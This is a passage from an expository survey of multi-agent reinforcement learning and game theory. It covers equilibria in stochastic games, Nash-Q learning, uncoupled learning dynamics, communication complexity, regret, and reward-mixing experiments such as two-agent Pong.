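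Their example has two players and two states. In state 1, player 1 chooses whether to keep play there or send it to state 2. In state 2, player 2 chooses whether to keep play there or send it back. The discount factor is 3/4. The table lists the rewards, followed by the Q-values in the game's only stationary equilibrium, meaning the only one in which each player's policy depends just on the current state:

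| | Player 1 keeps | Player 1 sends | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's reward** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 2's reward** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 1's Q-value** | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| **Player 2's Q-value** | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The players take turns and see everything, as in chess, but no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium:

- If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, which is worth 9 to it, compared with 4 for keeping.
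- If player 1 always sends, player 2 also prefers to send, for about 5.1 instead of 4.
- If player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep, for 4 instead of 0.
- If player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep, for 4 instead of 0, which leads back to the start.

In the equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Each player's probability makes the other indifferent between sending and not sending. Neither has private information to conceal, unlike players of hidden-card games, who randomise to avoid revealing their cards.

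The Q-values show that both players are indifferent, since each gets 4 from either of its actions, but they don't determine the probabilities. Finding the 2/3 also requires the value of state 1 to player 2, which a table of Q-values doesn't include. That value is 16/3, two thirds of the way from 4 to 6.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type, there is another with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium. For this game, we can get one by adding 0.25 to player 1's reward when player 1 sends or player 2 keeps, and to player 2's reward when player 2 sends or player 1 keeps. In the new game's only stationary equilibrium, both players send with probability 1/2, and all eight Q-values stay the same. For example, state 2 is now worth 5 to player 1 instead of 16/3, but the extra 0.25 keeps player 1's Q-value for sending at 0.25 + 3/4 × 5 = 4.

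So someone who knew both players' Q-values perfectly could not tell which of the two games they were playing, or whether player 1 sends half or two thirds of the time. In the small game, agent 1's values left out the other agent's, but here even a table of both players' values is not enough. Zinkevich and colleagues suggest that storing the state values as well might solve the problem, but in 2005 they knew of no algorithm that did so.

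They also tested how often value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the table from its latest values, fails in practice, using two-player games with random rewards in which both players act in every state. With ten states and three actions for each player, none of the versions of value iteration they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium in 26% of the games. In about 99% of the games, though, one version settled into a repeating cycle of policies. Such a cycle is a kind of equilibrium, because neither player gains by departing from it as long as both know where they are in the cycle. To predict the other player, an agent would then need to know the other's place in the cycle as well as its policies.

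### What this does to Nash-Q learning

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) presents Nash-Q learning as an extension of Q-learning to general-sum games. The method runs into both of the last two difficulties. After each step, the agent looks up the next state in the tables it keeps for itself and the others, treats the entries as a one-shot game, and computes a Nash equilibrium of that game. Each agent's equilibrium payoff becomes its value for that state, and the learning agent moves each table a little towards the corresponding agent's reward plus the discounted value.

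If the one-shot game has several equilibria, the agents have to choose the same one. In the battle of the sexes, for example, one equilibrium might give the first agent 2 and the second agent 1, while the other gives the reverse. Shoham and colleagues argue that the agents would need an "oracle" to coordinate their choices, and ask why they should then use learning for coordination. They add that an equilibrium, unlike a maximin policy, doesn't prescribe what an agent should do.

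The algorithm can fail on the two-state game even though the game has only one stationary equilibrium. Only one player chooses in each state, so the algorithm solves each one-shot game by picking the action with the higher Q-value for that player. Suppose the table starts with the correct values, and the algorithm breaks the ties by letting player 1 send and player 2 keep. After one update, sending is worth 5.25 to player 1 and 4.5 to player 2, compared with 4 for keeping, so both send. But when player 2 sends, state 2 is worth only 3 to player 1. In the next update, player 1 therefore values sending at 2.25 and keeping at about 4.9, and switches to keeping. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that if all values start at zero in this game, the algorithm never converges to the correct values, whichever rule it uses to pick an equilibrium from the Q-values.

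Hu and Wellman prove that Nash-Q converges if every one-shot game that arises during learning meets certain conditions. They also tested it in two grid games that break those conditions. It always converged in the first, which has one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three sets. This pattern is consistent with agents having trouble choosing among equilibria. Still, agents using Nash-Q were more likely to reach the best joint path than agents using ordinary Q-learning, and both agents did better even if only one of them used Nash-Q.

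### What an agent would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, ask what players must know about one another for a Nash equilibrium to follow. They start with a simple case, in which every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. The players' choices then form an equilibrium, because each player is responding as well as it can to the others. No player needs to know the others' payoffs, or even that the others are rational.

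Usually, though, players can only estimate what the others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call such an estimate a conjecture: a probability for each thing the other player might do. For two players, they prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if both players know:

- both players' payoffs;
- that both players are rational;
- both players' conjectures.

Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, her conjecture about what he will do, and that she will respond to that conjecture as well as she can. So he can give positive probability only to actions of hers that are best responses to it. The same applies to Rowena's view of Colin.

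In the battle of the sexes, the couple can both be rational, know all the payoffs, and still fail to meet. Suppose the opera lover expects the other to insist on football and so goes to the football, while the football lover expects the other to insist on opera and so goes to the opera. Each can explain the choice they expect from the other as a sensible response to some belief. But neither knows what the other actually expects, and even complete information about rewards doesn't include that.

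With three or more players, the conditions are stricter. The players' payoffs and rationality must still be mutually known, meaning that every player knows them. The conjectures must be common knowledge, so that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on. The players also need a common prior, which means that their probabilities can differ only because they have observed different things.

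Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which three players without a common prior are not in equilibrium, even though they are rational, they agree about what each individual player is likely to do, and all of this is common knowledge. Rowena and Colin play Matching Pennies, and Matt bets on the result. One bet pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they don't, and the other always pays 2. Everybody thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but Matt also thinks the coins will match three times out of four, so he expects 2.25 from the first bet and takes it. In an equilibrium the players would choose independently and the coins would match half the time, so Matt would expect only 1.5 from the first bet and would take the other.

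Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how a player might know what another player thinks with the example of a woman buying a car. She knows what statistics the salesman has seen about how customers bargain, so she knows what he expects of her. They don't want to make too much of the story.

The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by chance. The conditions are the same for every reward structure, so players in a zero-sum or shared-reward game also need to know more than each other's payoffs to meet them.

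### When general-sum behaviour is predictable

The claim that general-sum agents "cannot" anticipate one another is too strong. Some general-sum games are easier to predict than chess.

The simplest case is a game in which an agent has a dominant action, one that is better than its other actions whatever the others do. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. Someone who knows a player's payoffs and knows that the player is rational can therefore predict defection without knowing the player's beliefs. Predicting defection takes more knowledge if the players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, their actions cannot affect later play, so both defect if they are rational. A player who knows that the other is rational expects this, and so has no reason to cooperate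 in the ninth round either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, but each step back requires the players to know more about each other's reasoning.

Agents can also know another agent's dominant policy without being able to predict its action. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, whatever the others bid. Every bidder can predict that the others will follow this rule, but not what they will bid, because that depends on their private valuations.

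A player can sometimes predict another who has no dominant action by ruling out bad actions one step at a time. Suppose two fishing boats sell in the same market, where the price per tonne is 12 minus the total catch in tonnes. A boat that catches x tonnes while the other catches y earns x(12 − x − y). Its best catch is (12 − y)/2, which depends on y, so neither boat has a dominant catch. No rational skipper will catch more than 6 tonnes, the best response to a rival who catches nothing. Each skipper who knows this will catch at least 3, the best response to 6. Then neither will catch more than 4.5, or less than 3.75, and repeating this reasoning rules out every catch except 4.

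The skippers' interests are partly opposed and partly common, since they would each earn 18 by catching 3 tonnes but only 16 by catching 4. Even so, their payoffs determine what they will do. But each step in the argument needs another layer of knowledge: a skipper has to know that the other is rational, that the other knows she is rational, and so on. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent can learn from its own rewards which of its actions are never worth taking, but not which actions the others have ruled out for the same reason.

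The fishing game also has a potential function, a single function that changes by exactly as much as any agent's reward does when that agent alone changes its action. Here the function is 12x + 12y − x² − y² − xy, and its only peak is at 4 tonnes each. If the boats take turns choosing their best response, every change that increases a boat's reward also increases the function. Starting from 0 and 6 tonnes, the successive best catches are 3, 4.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 4. A Markov potential game meets the same condition for policies and returns, and Garrido-Merchán lists it among the general-sum games in which agents that learn independently provably reach an equilibrium.

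A potential function makes behaviour fully predictable only if it has a single peak. The battle of the sexes has a potential function with two peaks. Its value is 2 when the couple are together at either event, 1 when each is at their own favourite, and 0 when each is at the other's. If they adjust one at a time, they will end up together, but whether they are at the opera or the football depends on where they start and who moves first.

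Conventions can settle such cases. Aumann and Brandenburger say that driving on the right, if it is an accepted convention, is an equilibrium exactly when it is common knowledge that everyone is acting rationally. A convention can last even if some people would have preferred another one. Suppose the couple have gone to the opera every Friday for years. The football lover earns 1 instead of 2, but would earn nothing by going to the match alone. Anyone who knows this habit can predict where the couple will be on Friday without knowing who prefers football.

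## Can agents learn to reach an equilibrium while each knows only its own rewards?

The couple who go to the opera every Friday can predict each other without knowing each other's payoffs. Agents that play together for long enough might likewise reach an equilibrium by adjusting to what they see. Simple learning rules do reach one in two-player zero-sum games. In general-sum games, no simple rule always does, and agents that learn quickly from their own rewards may reach only a weaker kind of equilibrium.

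### Uncoupled learning

Learning is **uncoupled** if each agent uses its own reward function and the observed play, but never the others' reward functions. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) introduced the term. Fictitious play is uncoupled because a player needs only its own payoffs to respond to the average of its opponent's past play. Nash-Q is not, because each agent also keeps Q-tables for the other agents.

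Some agents have even less information. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, calls a learning rule completely uncoupled if it uses only the agent's own past actions and payoffs. An agent following such a rule may not even know that there are other players.

If each agent could use everyone's rewards, the problem would be trivial, because the agents could calculate an equilibrium and move straight to it. Hart and Mas-Colell think it is natural to restrict each agent to its own rewards, since it is much easier to see what other people do than why they do it.

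### A game that defeats uncoupled rules

Hart and Mas-Colell consider players who adjust their strategies smoothly in continuous time, without memory or randomness. The adjustment rules are uncoupled, meaning that each player's adjustments depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. The players don't have to improve their payoffs or act rationally in any other way. Even among games with only one equilibrium, no such rule always converges to the equilibrium and makes it stable, so that play returns to it after a small disturbance.

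One of the two proofs uses a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Each player chooses A or B and wants to differ from the next player: player 1 from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who differs from the next gets 1 for playing B, or an amount close to 1 for playing A. That amount may vary between players.

In the only equilibrium, all three players randomise. Player 1 is indifferent between A and B only if player 2 plays A with the right probability, and that probability depends on player 1's payoffs. In the same way, player 1's own equilibrium probability depends on player 3's payoffs. The proof uses this dependence:

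1. Suppose A and B pay the same for everyone, so each player plays A with probability 1/2 in equilibrium.
2. Raise player 3's payoff for succeeding with A from 1 to 1.1. Player 1's equilibrium probability rises to about 0.52, and the others stay at 1/2. If the rule converges, player 1 must stop adjusting at these probabilities.
3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. Under an uncoupled rule, player 1 therefore also stops adjusting at 0.52 in the original game, although the equilibrium there is 1/2.
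4. The same argument applies to any small change and to the other two players, so no player corrects its own drift from equilibrium.

The other players' reactions might still push player 1 back to 1/2, but such reactions cannot do this for all three players at once. Near the equilibrium, a 3 × 3 matrix describes how each player's rate of adjustment changes with each player's probability. The proof shows that its diagonal entries are all zero, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part, which is impossible if they add up to zero.

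Economists already knew that particular learning rules fail in some games. In 1964, for example, Shapley found a general-sum variant of rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never converges. Under those rules, players all respond sensibly to their payoffs, so the failures might have come from responding that way. Hart and Mas-Colell show that not knowing the other players' payoffs is enough to cause the failure.

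The proof doesn't work for two-player zero-sum games, because step 2 changes another player's payoffs but not player 1's. In a zero-sum game, changing one player's payoffs also changes the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, and that knowing a game belongs to one of these families gives a player information about the other's payoffs.

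They also compare their result with Aumann and Brandenburger's, which is that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's strategies are already in equilibrium. Uncoupled learners have the same information at every moment, but it may not lead them to an equilibrium if they start out of equilibrium.

### Memory, chance and anticipation

The impossibility result depends on the players having no memory and never experimenting at random. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium, one in which no player randomises, in any game that has one. Remembering only the last round is not enough in general.

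One simple rule is for a player to repeat her action if the last two rounds had the same outcome and her action was a best response to the others' actions, and otherwise to pick an action at random. The couple choosing between opera and football would pick at random until they had gone to the same event twice in a row, and then keep going there. They are equally likely to settle on either event.

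This is a search by trial and error, which can take a very long time. If ten players have two actions each and there is a single equilibrium, a round of random play reaches it one time in 1,024. The players need to reach it twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds.

Equilibria in which players randomise are harder to reach. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) describes procedures with finite memory and random experiments that bring play close to an equilibrium in every finite game. Some of these work even if a player never sees the others' actions. But *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg and Pastink, 2018) points out that such methods need very many rounds.

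Players can also use memory to anticipate their future payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Toonsi and Shamma, 2023) studies higher-order rules, in which a player keeps track of other quantities besides its current strategy. For example, a player can use a running average of its payoffs to estimate how they are changing, then respond to the payoffs it expects a little later. Such a rule is still uncoupled because it uses only the player's own payoffs.

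Suppose each player in Jordan's game shifts probability towards the action with the higher payoff, at a rate equal to half the difference between the two payoffs. Without anticipation, the players spiral away from the equilibrium. If they estimate the trend quickly and look ahead by between 0.5 and 2 units of time, they spiral back towards it. Multiplying all the payoffs by five leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the workable range to between 0.1 and 0.4, so a look-ahead of 1 no longer works.

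Toonsi and Shamma prove that no single higher-order rule of the type they study works in every game. If a game has an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability, some rule of this type converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. But every such rule fails in some rescaled version of Jordan's game, so the players can't pick a suitable rule without knowing something about the game.

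In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) extend the positive result to finite games in general and to players who see only the payoff of the action they took. They also construct pairs of games where a rule that learns one game's fully mixed equilibrium can never learn the other's.

Some equilibria, such as the couple's equilibrium in which both randomise, can be reached only by odd learning rules. A higher-order rule converges to that equilibrium only if it has internal quantities that are unstable on their own, which Toonsi and Shamma (2023) consider unsuitable in a model of learning.

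*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) reports that, for certain standard learning rules without extra memory, the stable outcomes are exactly the strict equilibria, in which each player has a single best action given what the others do. Both players going to the opera is one example. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) reports that nobody has yet found an easily computed rule that converges to an equilibrium in every game from every starting point.

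### How much agents have to reveal

Uncoupled agents could perhaps send each other the information they lack. Communication complexity measures how many bits they must exchange to find an equilibrium when each starts with only its own payoff table. The measure does not include computation time, and it assumes the agents are honest.

If agents must exchange many bits to find an equilibrium, no uncoupled learning rule, in which each agent knows only its own rewards, can reach one quickly. If two agents have 1,000 actions each, for example, seeing one action conveys about 10 bits, so a rule that reached an equilibrium in a few rounds would also find one by exchanging few bits.

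In 2004, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that when two players with n actions each look for an equilibrium in which neither randomises, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to n², the size of a payoff table. So they can do little better in that case than send a whole table. Goldberg and Pastink give a similar bound for exact equilibria with randomising. When the only equilibrium uses every action, a small change to any of one player's payoffs changes the other player's equilibrium probabilities, so the equilibrium depends on all of those payoffs.

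Exact equilibrium is a strict requirement, so researchers next studied approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Sampling from an exact equilibrium can always produce an approximate one that is short to write down, with each player randomising evenly over a list of about (log n)/ε² actions, possibly with repeats. If an outsider who knew both tables announced these lists, each player could use its own table to check that it had at most ε to gain by deviating.

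The players still have to exchange many bits to find the lists by themselves. Roughgarden presents a theorem by Babichenko and Rubinstein that, for any small enough constant ε, the number of bits must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The bound holds even if the players may use randomness and need to succeed only half the time. Göös and Rubinstein later raised the power to almost 2, so in the worst case the players have to exchange nearly as much as a whole table.

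The proof starts from a puzzle about a network of one-way paths. The solver knows where one path begins and has to find an end of some path. Following a path takes many steps, and if each player holds only part of the map, the players have to exchange information to follow it. The proof then turns the network into a continuous function whose fixed points, the points it maps to themselves, reveal path ends, and turns the function into a game whose approximate equilibria reveal its fixed points. A way to find approximate equilibria with little communication would therefore also solve the puzzle with little communication.

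These are the costs for two players with n actions each:

| Game | What they look for | Bits needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, and both know it | An equilibrium | 0 |
| Shared reward, and both know it | A best joint action | 0 with an agreed tie-breaking rule, otherwise at most about log₂ n |
| General-sum | An exact equilibrium | In proportion to n² |
| General-sum | An approximate equilibrium, for small constant ε | Almost n² |

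In the zero-sum case, each player only needs to calculate a maximin policy from its own table. In the shared-reward case, one player can announce its part of a best joint action, and the other responds. With 1,000 actions each, this announcement takes 10 bits, compared with a table of a million payoffs in the general-sum case. The first two rows assume the players know their payoffs from the start.

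Goldberg and Pastink also ask how close general-sum players can get to equilibrium with little communication, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They can reach an ε of 1/2 even if only one player can send messages. Player 1 starts with a row fixed in advance. Player 2 announces and plays the column that is her best response to that row. Player 1 then plays either the original row or his best response to the column, each with probability 1/2. Each player is best responding half the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 on average by switching strategies.

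One-way messages, however long, cannot guarantee any constant ε below 1/2. If both players can send messages, a number of bits that grows like a power of log n is enough for an ε of about 0.438. Without any messages, they can still guarantee an ε of 3/4. These are weak guarantees, since a player who can gain 0.438 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a strong reason to deviate.

### What agents reach from their own rewards

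Uncoupled agents can quickly reach a more modest goal, which involves regret. An agent's **regret** is how much more reward it would have earned on average by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. For example, a commuter who averaged 40 minutes by switching between routes, when one route would have averaged 35, has a regret of five minutes.

An agent can keep its regret low with a method called exponential weights:

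1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, work out what each action would have earned against what the others did, and multiply its weight by e^(η × that reward), where η is a small positive number.

The last step uses only the agent's own payoffs and the others' actions. Roughgarden shows that with n actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the expected regret after T rounds is at most of order √((log n)/T), whatever the other agents do. Ignoring the constant, this bound is about 0.03 for 1,000 actions after 10,000 rounds.

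Suppose that every agent has a regret of at most ε after T rounds. Let ρ be the record of play, which gives each joint action the share of rounds in which the agents played it. For every agent i and every fixed action a′, low regret means:

average over the rounds of rᵢ(a′, the others' actions) ≤ average over the rounds of rᵢ(the actions played) + ε

An average over the rounds is the same as an expected value under ρ, so we can rewrite this as:

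E_ρ[rᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E_ρ[rᵢ(a)] + ε

Here a is a joint action drawn from ρ, and a₋ᵢ is the other agents' part of it. If a mediator drew joint actions from ρ, no agent could gain more than ε by ignoring the mediator and always playing the same action. Game theorists call ρ an approximate **coarse correlated equilibrium**. It's "coarse" because each agent has to decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the mediator's instruction. The correlated equilibrium in the game of chicken met a stricter condition, since a driver had no reason to disobey even after hearing the instruction.

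Rock-paper-scissors shows how weak the coarse condition can be. Suppose two players cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step, so every round is a tie. Each earns 0, and would also average 0 by always playing the same throw, so neither has any regret. But a player who switched to paper whenever the cycle reached rock would win a third of the rounds and tie the rest, gaining an average of 1/3 per round.

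In zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, low regret gives a stronger result. If both players have low regret, their average policies are close to an equilibrium. In the example, each player used each throw a third of the time, and randomising in those proportions is the equilibrium policy.

In any two-player zero-sum game, if both agents have low regret, their average policies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 earned v on average and both agents have a regret of at most ε. Because agent 1 has low regret, no policy earns it more than v + ε against agent 2's average policy. Because agent 2 has low regret, no policy of agent 2 holds agent 1 below v − ε when agent 1 plays its average policy. Neither agent can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching from its average policy while the other keeps to its own.

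The argument needs both statements to be about the same number, so it doesn't work in general-sum games. In Roughgarden's example, two drivers meet at a crossing. If only one goes, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each gets 0 if both stop and −5 if both go. Suppose they have been taking turns, as if a traffic light were directing them. Each earns 0.5 on average and has no regret, since always stopping would have earned 0 and always going −2.

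With the light, each driver went half the time. But if they meet without it and each tosses a coin, both will go one time in four, and each expects to lose 1 per round, which is worse than always stopping. The drivers did well because the light coordinated their actions, and neither driver's average policy includes that coordination.

Agents can also aim for a correlated equilibrium by tracking internal regret, a finer kind of regret that compares each action with a substitute for it, such as playing paper whenever one played rock. Internal regret therefore includes the gain of 1/3. Talebi describes regret matching, in which an agent switches from its last action to another with a probability proportional to the average internal regret for that swap. If every agent does this, the long-run record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Talebi shows with Matching Pennies that short-run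 behaviour can still be unstable.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) note that uncoupled agents can reach correlated equilibria but not, in general, Nash equilibria. They suggest, half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which agents need some coordination in either the learning rule or the equilibrium.

### Games with many states

In a one-shot game, a computer given all the payoffs can calculate a coarse correlated equilibrium quickly. In a Markov game, the speed depends on whether the agents' policies must be stationary or may be non-stationary, meaning they can also depend on the number of steps so far.

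Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that even approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding one. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot two-player game is among the hardest problems in the class. The result holds for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and accuracy.

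Turn-taking matters to the proof because, when only one player's action counts in each state, a mediator has nothing to coordinate there. A coarse correlated equilibrium then amounts to a Nash equilibrium. The game in which players keep play in the current state or send it to the other has this form.

This bound concerns computing time, and it applies even when one computer knows the whole game. The bounds on communication apply to players who have unlimited computing time but each know only their own payoffs. No fast method for finding an equilibrium is known, and the conclusion that none exists depends on PPAD problems being hard, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved.

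Non-stationary policies avoid the difficulty. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 46 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight, so ignoring it causes little error. An algorithm can then work backwards from the last remaining step, as in a zero-sum game with a fixed number of steps, but computing a coarse correlated equilibrium of each stage game instead of a maximin policy.

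Agents that don't know the game can also learn such policies. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that needs experience proportional to the number of agents, whereas the experience needed by earlier methods for learning policies of this form grew exponentially with that number. The agents can run the algorithm without a central controller, but they need a shared source of randomness.

Restricting the rewards at each step often doesn't make Nash equilibria easier to compute. Kalogiannis (2024), in *Structure and Computation of Equilibria in Markov Games*, notes that computing one in a Markov game remains PPAD-hard even if no player's reward depends on anyone's actions. The players then compete only over which state comes next, and the transitions can reproduce any conflict that the rewards could. Two-player zero-sum and shared rewards are different because they also make the players'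 returns opposed and equal, respectively. For the intermediate case of a team with a shared reward playing against a single opponent, Kalogiannis gives a fast algorithm that approximates an equilibrium without restricting the transitions.

Until 2026, the known hardness results for stationary coarse correlated equilibria relied on players alternating control. In *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) prove that computing these equilibria is still hard when one player controls every transition, even with two players and two actions each. In such a game, a dam operator might decide how much water to leave for next year while a farmer downstream decides what to plant. Both choices affect both players' earnings, but only the operator's choice affects the state.

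The proof assumes that the equilibrium conditions hold from every state. When they need to hold only on average over the starting states, Farina and colleagues prove hardness for very precise approximations, but their hardness result for a fixed level of accuracy depends on a further unproved hypothesis. The problem would be easy if the farmer's choices alone determined the rewards, because one could solve for the farmer in each state and then solve a single-agent problem for the operator.

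When one player controls the transitions, no-regret learning can still find a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently if the agents may share a random draw before the game starts. The draw picks a stationary policy for each agent to follow throughout. Learning is efficient because only the operator's policy affects how often the game visits each state. But to predict the farmer, the operator would need to know the result of the draw as well as the current state.

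## What happens to trained agents when only the reward rule is changed?

In a simulated version of the dam and the farm, a researcher could change only the operator's and the farmer's rewards and keep the river, the crops and the possible actions the same. Many experiments with trained agents work like this, and changing the rewards usually changes what the agents do. That alone doesn't show that the agents know anything about one another's rewards, since each may have learned only which of its own actions lead to higher rewards.

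### Mixing the agents' rewards

A single number can turn a zero-sum game into a shared-reward one. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent i a private reward rᵢ and add a weighted average of the others' private rewards:

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λ × (the average of the other agents' private rewards)

They call the weight λ the agent's altruism level. If two agents have the same λ, their rewards are:

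| λ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Reward structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | r₁ − r₂ | r₂ − r₁ | Zero-sum |
| 0 | r₁ | r₂ | Selfish, usually general-sum |
| 1 | r₁ + r₂ | r₁ + r₂ | Shared |

With n agents, the mixed rewards sum to (1 + λ) times the total of the private rewards, so the game is still zero-sum at λ = −1. The reward becomes shared at λ = n − 1, where every other agent's reward counts as much as an agent's own. For seven agents, that is λ = 6.

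The two private rewards can be split into a common part C and an opposed part Z. Agent 1's mixed reward is then (1 + λ)C + (1 − λ)Z and agent 2's is (1 + λ)C − (1 − λ)Z, so they differ by 2(1 − λ)Z. As λ approaches 1, each agent can estimate the other's reward more closely from its own. The same happens as λ approaches −1, except that each agent has to reverse the sign of its own reward.

Behaviour can change more abruptly. Take Garrido-Merchán's prisoner's dilemma again, with 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. In a single round:

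- Below λ = 1/4, defecting is better whatever the other player does.
- Between 1/4 and 2/3, it is better to do the opposite of what the other player does.
- Above 2/3, cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

At λ = 1/2, for example, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 for defecting and 4.5 for cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 1.5 for defecting and 2.5 for cooperating. Either player could be the one to defect, and both prefer that role. This makes their choices hardest to predict in the middle range of λ, even if both know λ and all the payoffs.

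*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar weight to the logarithms of the payoffs, so a loss counts for more if the player who suffers it has little. Suppose a lone defector earns 4 and a lone cooperator earns 1, while each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a weight of 1/2 with ordinary payoffs, but at only about 0.26 with logarithms.

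### Pong under nine reward rules

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward weight across the full range from zero-sum to shared in the video game Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A separate neural network controlled each paddle. Each network received only the screen images and its own reward, and learned as if the other paddle were part of the environment.

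A player who missed the ball always got −1, and the other player got ρ. The researchers tried nine values of ρ. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum, and at ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever either misses, so the reward is shared. In the mixing formula, the private reward is −1 for missing the ball, and λ is −ρ.

Each pair trained for 50 rounds of 250,000 steps and then played ten test games, in which 1% of the actions were random. These are the averages:

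| ρ | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (zero-sum) | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 (shared) | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies were about seven hits long in the most competitive settings, shortened to about four near ρ = 0, and then lengthened again. Between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75, the average jumped from 6 hits to more than 400. Rally lengths there varied widely because the agents reached a strategy that could keep the ball in play almost indefinitely, but only in some rallies. In this strategy, both paddles moved to the top edge and hit the ball straight across to each other. At the edge, a random action can push a paddle in only one direction, which makes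 mistakes easier to correct.

When the reward for scoring, ρ, was positive, the player who had just scored often chose to serve. When ρ was zero or negative, serving could only lead to losses, so the players waited until a random action happened to be a serve. One of the four actions is a serve, so with 1% random actions this takes about 400 frames.

These figures describe how the players behaved, but they don't show that either network had learned what the other was rewarded for. One result suggests that neither had. In the zero-sum setting, both networks predicted positive returns for themselves in most positions, often near 0.5. Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate returns. Still, a player that knew the game was zero-sum and its opponent equally good would have predicted a return of about zero.

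The results for each value of ρ also seem to come from a single trained pair, so some differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance in training.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues extended the idea of a social dilemma, in which greed or fear discourages cooperation, to Markov games, where cooperating can take a long series of actions. They trained agents, sorted the resulting policies into cooperative and defecting ones, and played them against each other. They called a game a sequential social dilemma if the average returns had the structure of a social dilemma.

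In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. Firing earns nothing directly. The agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit agent stayed out for longer. The rewards were the same throughout, so the change in firing came from the environment.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. A capture rewards every wolf within a certain distance, and each gets a bonus if both are there. Raising the bonus or the distance, both of which are part of the reward rule, led to more joint captures. If the distance covered the whole map, the wolves would always share the reward.

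The researchers then changed the agents while keeping the rewards and environment fixed. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues suggest that aiming a beam and hunting as a pair are both harder to learn than the alternatives, so each requires a more capable network. An agent's behavior is therefore poor evidence of what it knows about the other's rewards. These agents treated one another as part of the environment and did not reason about each other's learning.

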